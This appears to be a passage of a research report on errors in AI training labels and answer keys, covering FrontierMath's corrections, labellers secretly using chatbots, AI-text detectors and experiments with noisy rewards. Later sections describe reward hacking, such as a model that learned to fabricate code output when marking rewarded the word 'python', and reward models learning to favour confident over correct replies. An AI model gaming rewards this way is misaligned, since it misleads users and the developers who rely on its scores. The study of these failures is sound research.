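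If the problems that Mercor's contractors write to make a model fail followed the figures in the first example, a developer who bought 10,000 of them would get about 2,050 with wrong answer keys, and reinforcement learning would penalise right answers to all of those. The errors in Humanity's Last Exam did not change how the models ranked, because every model lost points together. But that does not prevent harm in training, where the scores are used to change the model itself.

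Reusing questions that a model has already failed makes the problem worse. Suppose the developer gives the 239 kept questions to a better model, which misses only a quarter of the 190 with right keys but 98 per cent of the 49 with wrong ones. It fails about 48 of each kind, so half of the questions that look hardest have wrong keys. An engineer who collected the tasks that a model still failed after months of training would probably collect many with wrong keys.

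These figures are calculations, not measurements of any company's data, and developers may catch most such errors in review. The timing and scope of that review matter. Checking all 1,000 submissions before the screen would find 50 wrong keys, while checking only the 239 that survive it would find 49 with about a quarter of the work. Humanity's Last Exam rightly placed its review after the screen but did not require reviewers to check the answers fully.

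A developer could also drop the tasks that a model fails on every attempt. If the model matches the key at least once in eight attempts, then at least one solver besides the key's author can reach that answer. This filter would remove many wrong keys with little effort, but it would miss those that contain a mistake the model also makes. It would also discard the hardest valid tasks, which are often the ones the developer paid the most for.

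### FrontierMath's early estimates

Screening explains much less about the wrong answer keys in FrontierMath, a benchmark introduced in November 2024 by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. According to Live Science's *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills*, the problem writers included professors and winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The best models at the time solved 2 per cent of the problems. Screening out the problems those models could solve would have removed very few, whether their keys were right or wrong, as in the first row of the table above.

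A model submits a short program that returns its answer, usually a number or a formula, and another program compares that answer with the key, so the marking doesn't depend on a grader's taste.

Other mathematicians blind-reviewed the FrontierMath problems. According to systems-analysis.ru, a second review of 35 problems found two with wrong answers and six with missing assumptions. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm's account, puts the error rate found in early human reviews at about one in 20, close to the two in 35 with wrong answers. Value The Markets' *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors* gives a later estimate of 7 to 10 per cent.

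A sample of 35 is too small to estimate such a rate precisely. With two wrong answers, the 95 per cent interval runs from under 1 to about 19 per cent. The rate depends even more on what counts as an error. The "one in 20" figure left out the six missing assumptions found in the early review, which can leave a problem with no definite answer. If those count as errors, the rate was already up to 23 per cent, with an interval of about 10 to 40 per cent.

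Ordinary peer review has trouble catching these faults because solving the problems independently takes so long. Epoch AI estimates that a typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. A reviewer who solved everything from scratch would need months. Reading the author's solution is much faster, but the reviewer may then make the same unstated assumption as the author without noticing.

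### The 2026 review and version 2

In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged about a third of the problems. According to Value The Markets, the faults go beyond typos and make a problem ambiguous or impossible to answer correctly. Epoch AI decided to have humans examine every flagged problem, and told readers to treat earlier scores with caution until that was done.

Such a review would have been of little use in 2024, when models solved 2 per cent of the problems and a mismatch with the key almost always meant that the model was wrong. When models solve most of the problems, mismatches are rare enough to be worth a mathematician's time. A larger share of them also come from errors in the key, for the same reason that a screened exam contains so many errors.

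Epoch AI released version 2 on 12 June, and its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists the changes to the main set and to Tier 4, an extra set of exceptionally hard problems.

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 42.7% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38.0% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42.0% |

The hardest problems, in Tier 4, were no more likely than the others to contain errors, but Epoch AI removed a much larger share of the faulty ones. It removed 7 of 19 in Tier 4 and 5 of 128 in the other tiers. It doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps a small gap in a very hard problem undermines the whole solution, or too few people can repair such problems.

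The 42 per cent is the share of problems with errors of any kind, not the share with wrong keys. Some corrections changed a problem's wording, and others changed the answer or the program that checks it. Epoch AI doesn't say how many fell into each group. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a collection of posts about the update, scores rose while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same, as it did in *HLE-Verified*.

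Epoch AI's published changelog gives totals but doesn't describe the method. A search found no account from Epoch AI of which models took part, what they were given, or how many flags the human reviewers rejected. These details matter because the first flags covered a third of the 350 problems, or about 117, while the final total was 147 faulty problems. Even if every flag was correct, at least 30 faulty problems must have been found later or by other means, and more if the reviewers rejected many flags.

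Outsiders can do little to fill that gap, because Epoch AI has published only twelve of the problems. Keeping the rest private stops developers from training on them, but also stops groups like FutureHouse from checking the keys. OpenAI, which funded the test, has exclusive access to part of it. Because outsiders can't check most of its answers, FrontierMath is closer to commercial training data than Humanity's Last Exam is. Its errors lasted for a year and a half after the launch.

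Later scores give the new keys some support. Digital Applied reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored about 88 per cent on the corrected Tier 4. Two parties who make different mistakes seldom reach the same long number or formula, so most of the new keys are probably right. The evidence would be much weaker if similar models had proposed the corrections, because a model is likely to repeat its own earlier answers, including wrong ones.

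Epoch AI has since tried to avoid answer keys. A newer test of 68 problems asks models for complete proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, so no expert has to know the answer in advance. Someone still has to translate each problem into Lean, and if the translation is wrong, a valid proof doesn't solve the original problem. Google's Formal Conjectures project had already translated 50 of the problems, and Epoch AI had an AI translate the other 18. The translations have passed a first review, but Epoch AI warns that its staff are not Lean experts and that errors may remain.

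## Labels that experts write with AI help

Alibaba's auditors of Humanity's Last Exam had to guard against experts accepting a plausible answer because a model had proposed it. Experts can make the same mistake when they first write a label. Developers pay experts partly for their independence, but an expert who is short of time may secretly ask a chatbot, or the developer may show the expert a model's suggestion before asking for a judgement.

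### Deadlines, pay and monitoring

Most public accounts of this work come from labellers who stay anonymous because their contracts forbid them to discuss it. Companies have confirmed only some of what these labellers say.

Bianet interviewed a communications expert, whom it calls Victoria, about her work for a company it doesn't name. She says the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task soon after she started, and that labellers got no pay for tasks that ran over. The number of labellers on the project tripled. Her own work fell from 20 hours a week to three hours in her last two weeks, and team leaders rarely answered questions about changing guidelines.

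The reporter who interviewed Katya also spoke to a retail expert whose job was to write requests that a model would fail. The expert said her time limit per task fell from eight hours to five, and then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software on her computer and asked two chatbots how to make her request harder for them. She then asked another chatbot to check whether the result sounded like AI and, if it did, to make it sound more human.

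She had a financial reason to do it. If a task still takes eight hours but the company pays for only three and a half, the expert earns 44 per cent of the stated hourly rate. An expert who uses a chatbot to finish within the paid time earns the full rate.

Her labels may still have been right, since she could have written the answer key or rubric herself. None of these accounts measures whether shorter time limits led to more errors, but any hurried labeller can take the same shortcut by using a chatbot.

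In January 2026 a Mercor spokeswoman confirmed in Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* that the company had caught some contractors using AI to critique the AI. She said contractors must install time-tracking software, partly to prevent this. Mercor sells human expertise, so it had little reason to invent the problem.

In November 2025 Mercor suddenly told thousands of contractors that a project for Meta was ending because of "project scope changes", according to an email that Business Insider saw. Contractors said Mercor then offered them similar work for less money. One who accepted said the tasks were nearly identical but paid $5 less an hour, according to VnExpress' *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*. Mercor's head of communications, Heidi Hagberg, called the claims "inaccurate". She has also said that contract projects can pause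 or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who expected something like a full-time job.

The Meta project involved describing social media videos, so it is weak evidence about specialist work. But a consultant whom Bianet calls Deniz describes a similar ending to his work for the Russian technology company Yandex. After two years, he and the other experts on a team of 30 learned by email that their project was over.

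Some complaints have reached the courts. According to Bianet, Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid waiting time and intrusive screen monitoring. The settlement ends the case without a court deciding whether those claims are true. Bianet also reports that Surge AI faces claims of wage theft.

### How often labellers use AI

In the best-known study, from 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of crowd workers used a language model on a summarising task. Chatbots have since improved and become much more common. In 2025 Zhang and colleagues reported that 34 per cent of participants on Prolific, the website that supplied crowd workers for the restaurant and TikTok studies, admitted using language models to answer open-ended questions. The true share may be higher, because people may underreport something they aren't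 supposed to do.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2025 figure and adds a survey of researchers, run from August 2025 to March 2026. Of 100 respondents who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI use. One suspicious answer was enough for a researcher to count, so 44 per cent is not the share of workers who used AI. The survey also misses any use that researchers failed to notice. Researchers with more than five years' experience reported AI use more often (60 per cent), perhaps because they had run more studies or knew better what to look for.

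Most of the 44 researchers who found AI use had expected it. Thirty-one had taken precautions, usually warnings or attention checks, and about a third of those 31 had disabled copying and pasting. These figures leave out researchers who found no AI use, so they can't show how often the precautions worked. Six of the 44 kept the suspect answers in their data without marking them. Of the 155 researchers who responded to the survey, nine admitted using AI to fill in parts of it.

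Even a minority of AI users can weaken a majority vote. Suppose three workers label each item, each has a 34 per cent chance of copying the same chatbot, and the chatbot gives everyone the same answer. At least two of them copy it with probability

3 × 0.34² × 0.66 + 0.34³ = 0.27.

The chatbot's answers alone would then determine the "human" majority on about a quarter of items. The true share is probably lower for tasks that only require ticking a box, since workers gain less from asking a chatbot.

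None of these figures covers paid experts. Mercor said it had caught "some" contractors, which could mean a dozen people or several thousand. Experts stand to lose better-paid work if a company catches them using AI, but their tasks are also longer and harder, so a chatbot saves them more time. We can't tell from the crowd figures whether experts use AI more or less than crowd workers do.

### When the labeller sees a suggestion first

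Developers can also use AI openly in labeling by asking people to review a model's suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested the effects of this with 410 crowd workers from Prolific. The workers read excerpts from recorded community conversations and marked the themes in each. The main experiment used 200 excerpts from discussions in New York about health and Covid vaccination, and 20 possible labels such as "mistrust or skepticism".

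Some workers saw no suggestions. Others saw labels that GPT-4 proposed, shown as a list below the excerpt, as the same list with a note that it came from AI, or as options already highlighted. Each worker saw only one version, and five workers labelled each excerpt.

| | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five workers chose | 40% | 81 to 87% |
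| GPT-4's labels that all five workers chose | 8% | 28 to 38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score against the workers' majority labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The last row compares workers who saw no suggestions with those who saw them as a list. GPT-4's labels were the same in both cases, but its score rose by 0.32 because the workers' labels had moved closer to its own. A developer who used the assisted labels as an answer key would greatly overestimate the model.

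The suggestions did not save time, although Schroeder and colleagues had predicted before collecting the data that they would. Workers who saw suggestions also had to rate how helpful they were, which may account for some of the extra seconds these workers took. They generally felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as other workers. A note that the suggestions came from AI made no notable difference to how helpful workers found them.

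The experiment can't show whether the labels became more or less accurate, because many excerpts have several defensible readings. For example, the majority marked "basing decisions on data" as a reason for getting vaccinated in 4 excerpts without GPT-4's suggestions and in 19 with them. The suggestions may have led workers to mark a theme that wasn't there, or to notice one they had overlooked among 20 options. To help settle this, the community workers who devised the themes could have relabelled those excerpts without seeing either set of answers.

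GPT-4's labels agreed more closely with those of Llama, an open model from Meta (an average F1 of 0.62), than either model's labels did with those of the unassisted workers (0.47 and 0.44). The models may have shared an interpretation that the people did not, so asking a second model to check the suggestions would not have shown whether they were correct.

Schroeder and colleagues suggest that experts might resist suggestions better than crowd workers, but they didn't test any experts. Experts' knowledge better equips them to reject a bad suggestion, though accepting one is tempting under a tight deadline. When HealthBench's physicians edited the newer models' replies, the scores barely changed, perhaps because the physicians deferred to the models.

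### Why agreement rises when accuracy doesn't

Suppose three accountants decide whether replies to tax questions are acceptable. They all see a model's suggestion, and each accepts it on some replies and ignores it on the rest. The model is right 80 per cent of the time, and so is each accountant when working alone. The mistakes the accountants make when working alone are independent of each other and of the model's mistakes.

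Two accountants who judge alone agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Two who both accept the suggestion always agree. If each accepts it on a share s of replies, their agreement is therefore

s² + (1 − s²) × 0.68.

| Share of suggestions accepted without thought | Each accountant is right | Two accountants agree | Majority of three is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 68% | 90% |
| 50% | 80% | 76% | 85% |
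| 80% | 80% | 88% | 81% |
| 100% | 80% | 100% | 80% |

Agreement among the accountants rises from 68 to 100 per cent, but none of them becomes more accurate. Their majority vote becomes less accurate because they now share the model's mistakes. When they accept all of the model's answers, the developer is paying three accountants to return the same answers the model gave.

These figures assume that the accountants accept good and bad suggestions equally often. If they accepted every correct suggestion and judged for themselves whenever the model was wrong, each would be correct 96 per cent of the time (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8). Real experts are probably somewhere between these two cases. Agreement would rise in both, so a developer has to measure accuracy separately to learn whether the suggestions helped.

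### Text detectors

Text detectors are programs that estimate whether a person or a model wrote a passage. In July 2026 Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced a test of three commercial detectors. It used 495 passages that 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists wrote before 2022, and therefore before ChatGPT. Three current models wrote 297 passages from a short, simple prompt and another 297 from a prompt with five samples of an author's work and instructions to imitate the style.

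| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages that the detector flagged as AI | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| AI passages it missed, simple prompt | 0% | 1% | under 1% |
| AI passages it missed, imitating an author | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| AI passages it missed, imitating a scientist | 25% | 24% | 29% |

The detectors are therefore good at catching someone who pastes in a chatbot's first draft, but much worse when that person makes a small effort to hide that they used one, as the retail expert did. Imitations of scientific writing were the hardest to catch, which is a problem for developers who buy labels from scientists. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote these imitations, Pangram missed 16 of 33.

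Epoch AI used passages of about 500 words, but many labels are far shorter. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes tests by Jabarian and Imas in which commercial detectors lost accuracy on passages of under 50 words. Some labels, such as an answer key of "$1,200" or a choice between two replies, contain no prose for a detector to examine. An expert can also take a chatbot's answer and explain it in their own words, so that the writing is human even though the judgement came from the chatbot. Velutharambath and colleagues note that text a person and a model wrote together is even harder to identify.

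Even a low false positive rate can harm an honest expert who submits many pieces of work. If a detector wrongly flags 4 per cent of human passages, an expert who submits 50 honest ones has an 87 per cent chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.96⁵⁰). The risk would vary between writers, since 16 of Originality.ai's 19 false flags were on fiction. The two detectors with no false flags look much safer, but none of the test passages was a rubric, and rubrics are normally plain and repetitive.

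Of the 44 researchers in the crowdsourcing survey who noticed AI use, 17 blocked the workers they suspected and seven withheld their pay. Most had relied on clues such as writing style and speed, and only five had used a detector. A company that suspects an expert of using AI can reasonably ask how they reached an answer, but suspicion is a poor reason to refuse payment.

### Recorded work sessions

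Software that records a labeller's screen can show what a detector can't, such as a chatbot in another window or an answer that appears all at once. A recording might also capture the expert looking up a rule or trying a calculation, which would be direct evidence of independent work.

The software misses anything that happens off the computer. A labeller can ask a chatbot on a phone and type the answer by hand, or switch the software off, as the retail expert did. Mercor's statement shows that its checks catch some people, but not how many they miss.

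Workers say the software also penalises honest effort. A television producer who worked for Mercor told the reporter who interviewed Katya that if he didn't type for a few minutes, the software prompted him to say whether he was working. The company could deduct time the software classed as unproductive. An expert reading a long contract or working out a proof on paper may look idle.

The same producer switched the software off while he read instructions, and kept working without pay when a task ran over. Other workers probably do this too, which would make tasks look quicker than they are. A manager who used those records to set the next time limit would set it too low.

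Recordings also create a privacy risk. Bianet reports that Mercor faced several class-action lawsuits in April 2026 after a security breach exposed recorded job interviews, facial data and screenshots of workers' computers. A doctor or lawyer who does this work in the evening may have confidential files on the same computer. Using a separate computer or making only a short recording of a few agreed tasks would reduce the risk, but someone would still have to pay for the computer and watch the recordings.

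### Judging before the suggestion appears

When a developer wants labellers to use a model's suggestions, the simplest protection is to ask for their own answer first. For example, an accountant marks a reply acceptable or not, and the software stores that answer before showing the model's suggestion. The accountant may then change the answer, and the developer keeps both versions.

Comparing the accountant's answers before and after seeing the AI's suggestions would show whether the suggestions helped. Suppose the accountant changes 20 of 100 answers, and an adjudicator who can't see which answer came first finds that 14 changes corrected a mistake and 6 introduced one. The suggestions raised the accountant's accuracy by 8 percentage points. The developer could use the final answers for training and the first answers to measure agreement between accountants or to test the model.

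Asking labellers for a first judgement before showing them an AI suggestion protects only against the influence of suggestions that the developer controls. A labeller who has already asked a chatbot will enter its answer as their first judgement. Others may guess quickly because they know that help is coming, which would make the suggestions look more useful than they are.

The main drawback for an honest worker is that judging first and then reviewing a suggestion takes longer than doing either alone. If the company sets one time limit for both steps, it restores the pressure that encouraged shortcuts. A developer could save money by hiding the suggestions on a random tenth of the items. Comparing the labels on those items with the rest would show how far the suggestions shift the labels overall, though not which individual answers they changed.

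### Labelling the same text months later

*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) proposes checking for patterns in how people change their minds. One expert reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels for its role in the story, such as "contact" or "disruption". The reader did this three times for each myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Claude, Gemini and Qwen models did the same task ten times each, with much less time between attempts.

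The human reader divided the myths in similar places each time but often chose different labels. Cohen's kappa between the reader's attempts was 0.47 to 0.73 for where segments began and 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels. The models repeated their labels much more consistently, with kappas of 0.50 to 0.85. Shvets therefore suggests that supposedly human labels look like a model's work if they are as stable as the segment boundaries.

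One reader and three myths can illustrate this idea but are too few to establish it. The reader invented the seven categories, and another expert might apply them more consistently. On one myth, the difference between the two kappas was 0.30 for the human and 0.29 for Gemini, so the pattern doesn't always distinguish human from model. Shvets reasonably argues that the longer intervals can't explain the human pattern, because the boundaries and labels came from the same attempts. But time may affect people's choice of labels more than their sense of where a new scene begins.

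The check makes most sense for tasks where several readings are legitimate. It would work very poorly for factual tasks, because an accountant who answers "$1,200" in both January and June has good reason to be consistent. It could also miss AI use, since someone who used one version of a chatbot in January and a newer one in June might get different labels and pass as human.

A second round of labeling costs as much as the first, and the developer has to wait months for the result. The same expert must also still be available, which is hard to arrange when projects end by email without notice. If the company treated consistent labels as suspicious, an expert who had worked out clear rules and followed them both times could lose the job.

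## What label errors do to a trained model

A few wrong labels do a lot of harm if the trained model learns a general rule from them, but otherwise they do little. Researchers can test whether this happens by training models on labels with known errors. Nearly all of these experiments use public data and open models, and most of the models are small, so the results may not carry over exactly to the private labels used to train commercial chatbots.

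### Eleven consultants, eleven models

An early experiment, *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023), showed how disagreement between experts carries over to the models trained on their labels. It used labels from 11 intensive-care consultants in Glasgow, who had each rated the same 60 patient snapshots from A (fairly stable) to E (severely unstable). Each snapshot contained six figures, including heart rate, blood pressure and the doses of two drugs.

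The researchers trained a separate random forest, a model that takes a vote among many decision trees, on each consultant's ratings. They then ran all 11 models on 2,600 snapshots from another database, half from patients about to leave intensive care alive and half from patients about to die. Cohen's kappa between pairs of models averaged 0.255 and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. Agreement was slightly lower for the patients who left alive (0.21) than for those who died (0.28).

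The models repeated the consultants' grading habits on the new patients. One consultant had given the middle grade, C, to 3 per cent of the snapshots, and that consultant's model gave it to 1 per cent of the new ones. Another consultant had given a C to 37 per cent, and the model trained on those ratings gave it to 13 per cent. Both consultants had rated consistently enough for a model to reproduce their ratings well, so they probably disagreed about what counts as a C.

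Taking a majority vote of all 11 consultants did not help. A model trained on those majority labels had an F1 score of only 0.254 out of 1. When Sylolypavan and colleagues limited the vote to consultants whose own ratings a model could reproduce well, the score rose to 0.438, higher than that of almost every model trained on one consultant's labels. They recommend checking how well a model can learn each expert's labels before combining them.

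This experiment isn't enough to support that advice. An expert can be consistent but wrong, like the accountants with the outdated guide. When the researchers used five hours of readings per patient and more lenient cut-offs, the selective vote was only slightly better than the full one. In that test, the more learnable a consultant's ratings were, the worse the model trained on them tended to be (a correlation of −0.51).

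Some of the disagreement between models probably came from having only sixty examples. One consultant gave only one snapshot an E, which is hardly enough to teach a model what an E looks like. The test also treated an A as a prediction that the patient would leave within the hour and an E as a prediction of death, though the consultants had only rated how ill each patient was.

A search found later papers that cite the experiment, but no larger repeat of it. *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* cites it to argue that humans must correct labels made by AI, but the experiment is weak support for that because its 11 human experts disagreed with each other. *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* found that people assessing wounds agreed more when they had more relevant training. Models trained on labels from better-trained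 people might therefore disagree less, but that study did not train a model on each person's labels.

### How a wrong answer key acts in reinforcement learning

The Glasgow models learned directly from the labels, whereas in reinforcement learning the answer key only scores a language model's own attempts. Most of the experiments on this use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the model answers each question several times. The *advantage* of each answer is

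(its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the answer key gives $2,000 for the laptop question when the right answer is $1,200. The model answers eight times, giving $1,200 five times, $2,000 twice and $800 once. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each $2,000 answer has an advantage of 1.73, while the other six, including the five right ones, have an advantage of −0.58. Training on these answers makes the model more likely to answer $2,000 and less likely to answer $1,200.

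If none of the eight answers is $2,000, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. A wrong key that the model never matches therefore mainly wastes computing time, and a wrong key does the most harm when it matches a mistake the model already makes. When experts write tasks to defeat a model, a task is accepted only if the model's answer differs from the key, so the wrong keys in these tasks are somewhat less dangerous than you would expect from their number.

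Training may produce far fewer wrong rewards than there are wrong answer keys. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment that used a model's own most common answers as keys. At the start of training, only 37 per cent of the keys were right, but 92 per cent of the rewards were. Most of the model's wrong answers didn't match the wrong keys either, so they correctly scored 0.

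### Models that improved with random rewards

Experiments by Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Spurious Rewards* seemed to show that correct labels hardly mattered. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, with five kinds of reward. They tested it on MATH-500, a public set of 500 mathematics problems, where it scored 49.4 per cent before training.

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
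|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| An answer known to be incorrect | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (half of all answers, at random) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Two other model families, Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute for AI's open model OLMo, mostly gained little from random or incorrect rewards and sometimes got worse.

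Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen often wrote its reasoning as Python code, although it couldn't run the code. It did this in 65 per cent of answers before training and more than 90 per cent afterwards, even when the rewards were random. Answers with code were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for answers without it.

That habit can explain only part of the gain. A model that used code every time would score 60.9 per cent if the accuracy of each style stayed the same, but the model trained on random rewards scored about 71 per cent.

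Random rewards can change a model because of *clipping*, a rule that limits how far an update can move a word's probability. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with limits of 0.8 and 1.2 times the old probability. For a word with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit applies. On average, this makes words the model already favours even more likely.

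Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen already favoured the right answers because it had memorised them. Given only the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen completed the rest word for word 54.6 per cent of the time and answered 53.6 per cent of the problems correctly. Llama's figures were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On a set of problems published after Qwen's release, Qwen completed none and answered 2 per cent correctly.

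They then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems that it could not have seen. It improved steadily with correct rewards, gained nothing reliable from random ones, and quickly got worse when the researchers rewarded only wrong answers. This supports their explanation, though they changed the scoring as well as the questions, by giving partial credit for near misses. Shao and colleagues' results also fit the explanation. On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, random and incorrect rewards each added 10.2 points. On the 2025 edition, which the model couldn't have memorised, training with any reward other than correct answers changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

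Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question the scores that this and similar papers report for models before training. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model prompted with a few worked examples. Part of Qwen's gain may have come just from learning the expected format.

Researchers still disagree about what causes the gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) links them to memorisation shortcuts in specific layers of the model, whereas *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards can help even when the model has not memorised the questions. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* warns that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect any real improvement in ability, so the result is a poor reason to buy careless labels.

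### How many wrong labels a model can tolerate

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of the "incorrect" labels in *Spurious Rewards* and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and sometimes the marking program had failed to recognise the same answer in another form. After a fuller check with OpenAI's models and by hand, they removed 16.4 per cent of the labels.

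Zhu and Kang then trained the same Qwen model on the remaining 12,769 problems, all with wrong keys. It scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on correct keys; the gap in the original experiment was 5 points. It did no better than a model rewarded only for the format of its answers. During training it earned 149 per cent more reward than the model trained on correct keys, because the wrong keys were its own typical mistakes and it could easily repeat them.

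Keys that were random whole numbers did even more damage, leaving the model worse than before training. This is surprising because a model should rarely match a random number. GRPO may partly explain this, because it gives a lucky match a very large advantage, 3.9 if one answer out of 16 matches.

The next table compares these results with others that Gupta and Joshi report. A "reversed" reward gives 0 to right answers and 1 to wrong ones.

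| Model | Faulty labels or rewards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 10% of keys wrong | 1.5 points lower on average |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | All keys wrong | 9.8 points lower on average |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rewards reversed on 40% of questions | 72.0% instead of 75.9% on MATH-500 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rewards reversed on 30% of questions | Training collapsed |

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct labels with the model's most frequent wrong answers and found little loss in most settings when up to 30 per cent of the labels were wrong. Qwen tolerated up to 70 per cent in mathematics and science, but both Qwen and Llama did worse at 50 per cent on graph problems. Zhu and Kang say no level is safe, but their loss of 1.5 points at 10 per cent is not far from the "little loss" at 30 per cent. A model's prior knowledge of the subject seems to matter at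 least as much as the share of wrong labels.

Zhu and Kang's second experiment is more relevant to anyone who buys labels, because it used mistakes people had actually made. They took 600 training examples from BIRD, a public dataset for turning questions into database queries. One researcher proposed corrections, a second checked them, and a third settled any disputes. They found faults in 372 examples (62 per cent). Five models trained on the original labels were 5.7 to 12.1 per cent less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

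The five models had 32 to 685 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), many more than the other models in these studies, so size alone didn't protect them from label errors. But 62 per cent is far above the estimated share of wrong answer keys in the expert-written exams. The corrected examples may also have taught the models conventions that the corrected test shared, such as how to read an ambiguous question.

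Better training methods have not made up for bad labels. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed adjusting the training to allow for known error rates. Zhu and Kang tested this method, giving it the true error rates, and four others with half of the answer keys wrong. All five fell 3.1 to 7.3 points short of ordinary training on correct keys. Cai and colleagues' correction assumes that every question is equally likely to have a wrong key, but the errors cluster on particular kinds of question.

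### Random and systematic errors in training

A model can survive many random errors because right answers still earn more on average. Suppose the marking accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of right ones. A right answer then earns, on average,

J = 1 − a − b

more than a wrong one. If 40 per cent of rewards are reversed at random, J is 0.2, which is small but still points the model towards the right answers. At 50 per cent, J is 0 and the rewards contain no information.

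In theory, a model learns more slowly as J shrinks and gets worse when J is negative. Gupta and Joshi report that experiments on programming tasks in *Rate or Fate?* (2026) broadly agree. With J at 0.3, models scored 16.0 when most of the errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors. But a positive J does not guarantee learning. Llama collapsed when 30 per cent of rewards were reversed, even though J was still 0.4.

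Systematic errors can do more damage than random ones, even at a lower rate. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and OLMo models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They could compute every right answer, so they could add errors to the marking and still measure true accuracy. Random errors mostly slowed learning, and the final scores were similar.

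They then accepted any answer within a certain distance of the right one, and the models learned to get close but stopped improving. Next, they accepted near misses on only one side, such as answers that were too high. This halved the range of wrong answers that earned a reward, so the marking made fewer errors at the start, but the models ended up worse. The one-sided errors kept pushing the models in the same direction, as the accountants' guide would if it always allowed too large a deduction.

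The worst errors rewarded behaviour that interfered with answering correctly. When the marking accepted every answer that contained the word "python", the model learned to write code and make up the code's output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent under correct marking. When the marking accepted every answer that contained "Certainly", which a model can add to a good answer without spoiling it, accuracy levelled off at 64.3 per cent. Using correct marking at one step in ten largely repaired the milder cases, but the "python" case needed correct marking at every second step.

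These errors were artificial, and a model doesn't always learn to exploit real ones. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi trained models on a public set of programming tasks whose automatic tests accept some faulty programs. They report that the faulty tests raised the reward during training by about 8 points but changed the score on new tasks by only 0.2. The models were rewarded for some faulty programs but didn't learn to write more of them.

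The same distinction matters for comparisons. Suppose labellers compare 100 pairs of replies, each with one right reply and one wrong one. The more confident-sounding reply is right in 80 pairs and wrong in 20. One group of labellers makes random mistakes on 20 of the pairs. Another group always picks the more confident reply, so it also mislabels 20 pairs.

| | Random mistakes | Always picks the confident reply |
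|---|---|---|
| Correct choices when the confident reply is right (80 pairs) | 64 | 80 |
| Correct choices when the confident reply is wrong (20 pairs) | 16 | 0 |
| Total correct choices | 80 | 80 |

Both groups choose the right reply 80 per cent of the time. The first group does so whatever the reply's tone, so a reward model that can recognise right replies will learn to score them about 1.4 points higher than wrong ones (the natural logarithm of 0.8 / 0.2), and more comparisons will make that estimate more precise. The second group always chooses the more confident reply, so a model trained on its labels will learn to reward confidence rather than correctness, and more comparisons will reinforce that mistake.

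Labellers who always pick the confident reply agree on every pair, so measuring agreement would favour the wrong group. Even with perfect labels, a reward model that can't distinguish right replies from wrong ones may learn to favour confidence, because the confident reply is right in 80 of the 100 pairs.

If a chatbot can raise its score by sounding confident, training will teach it to sound confident even when it is wrong. Confidence was a fairly good sign that an answer was right when the labellers made their choices, but after training it no longer is.

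### Training a model to convince people

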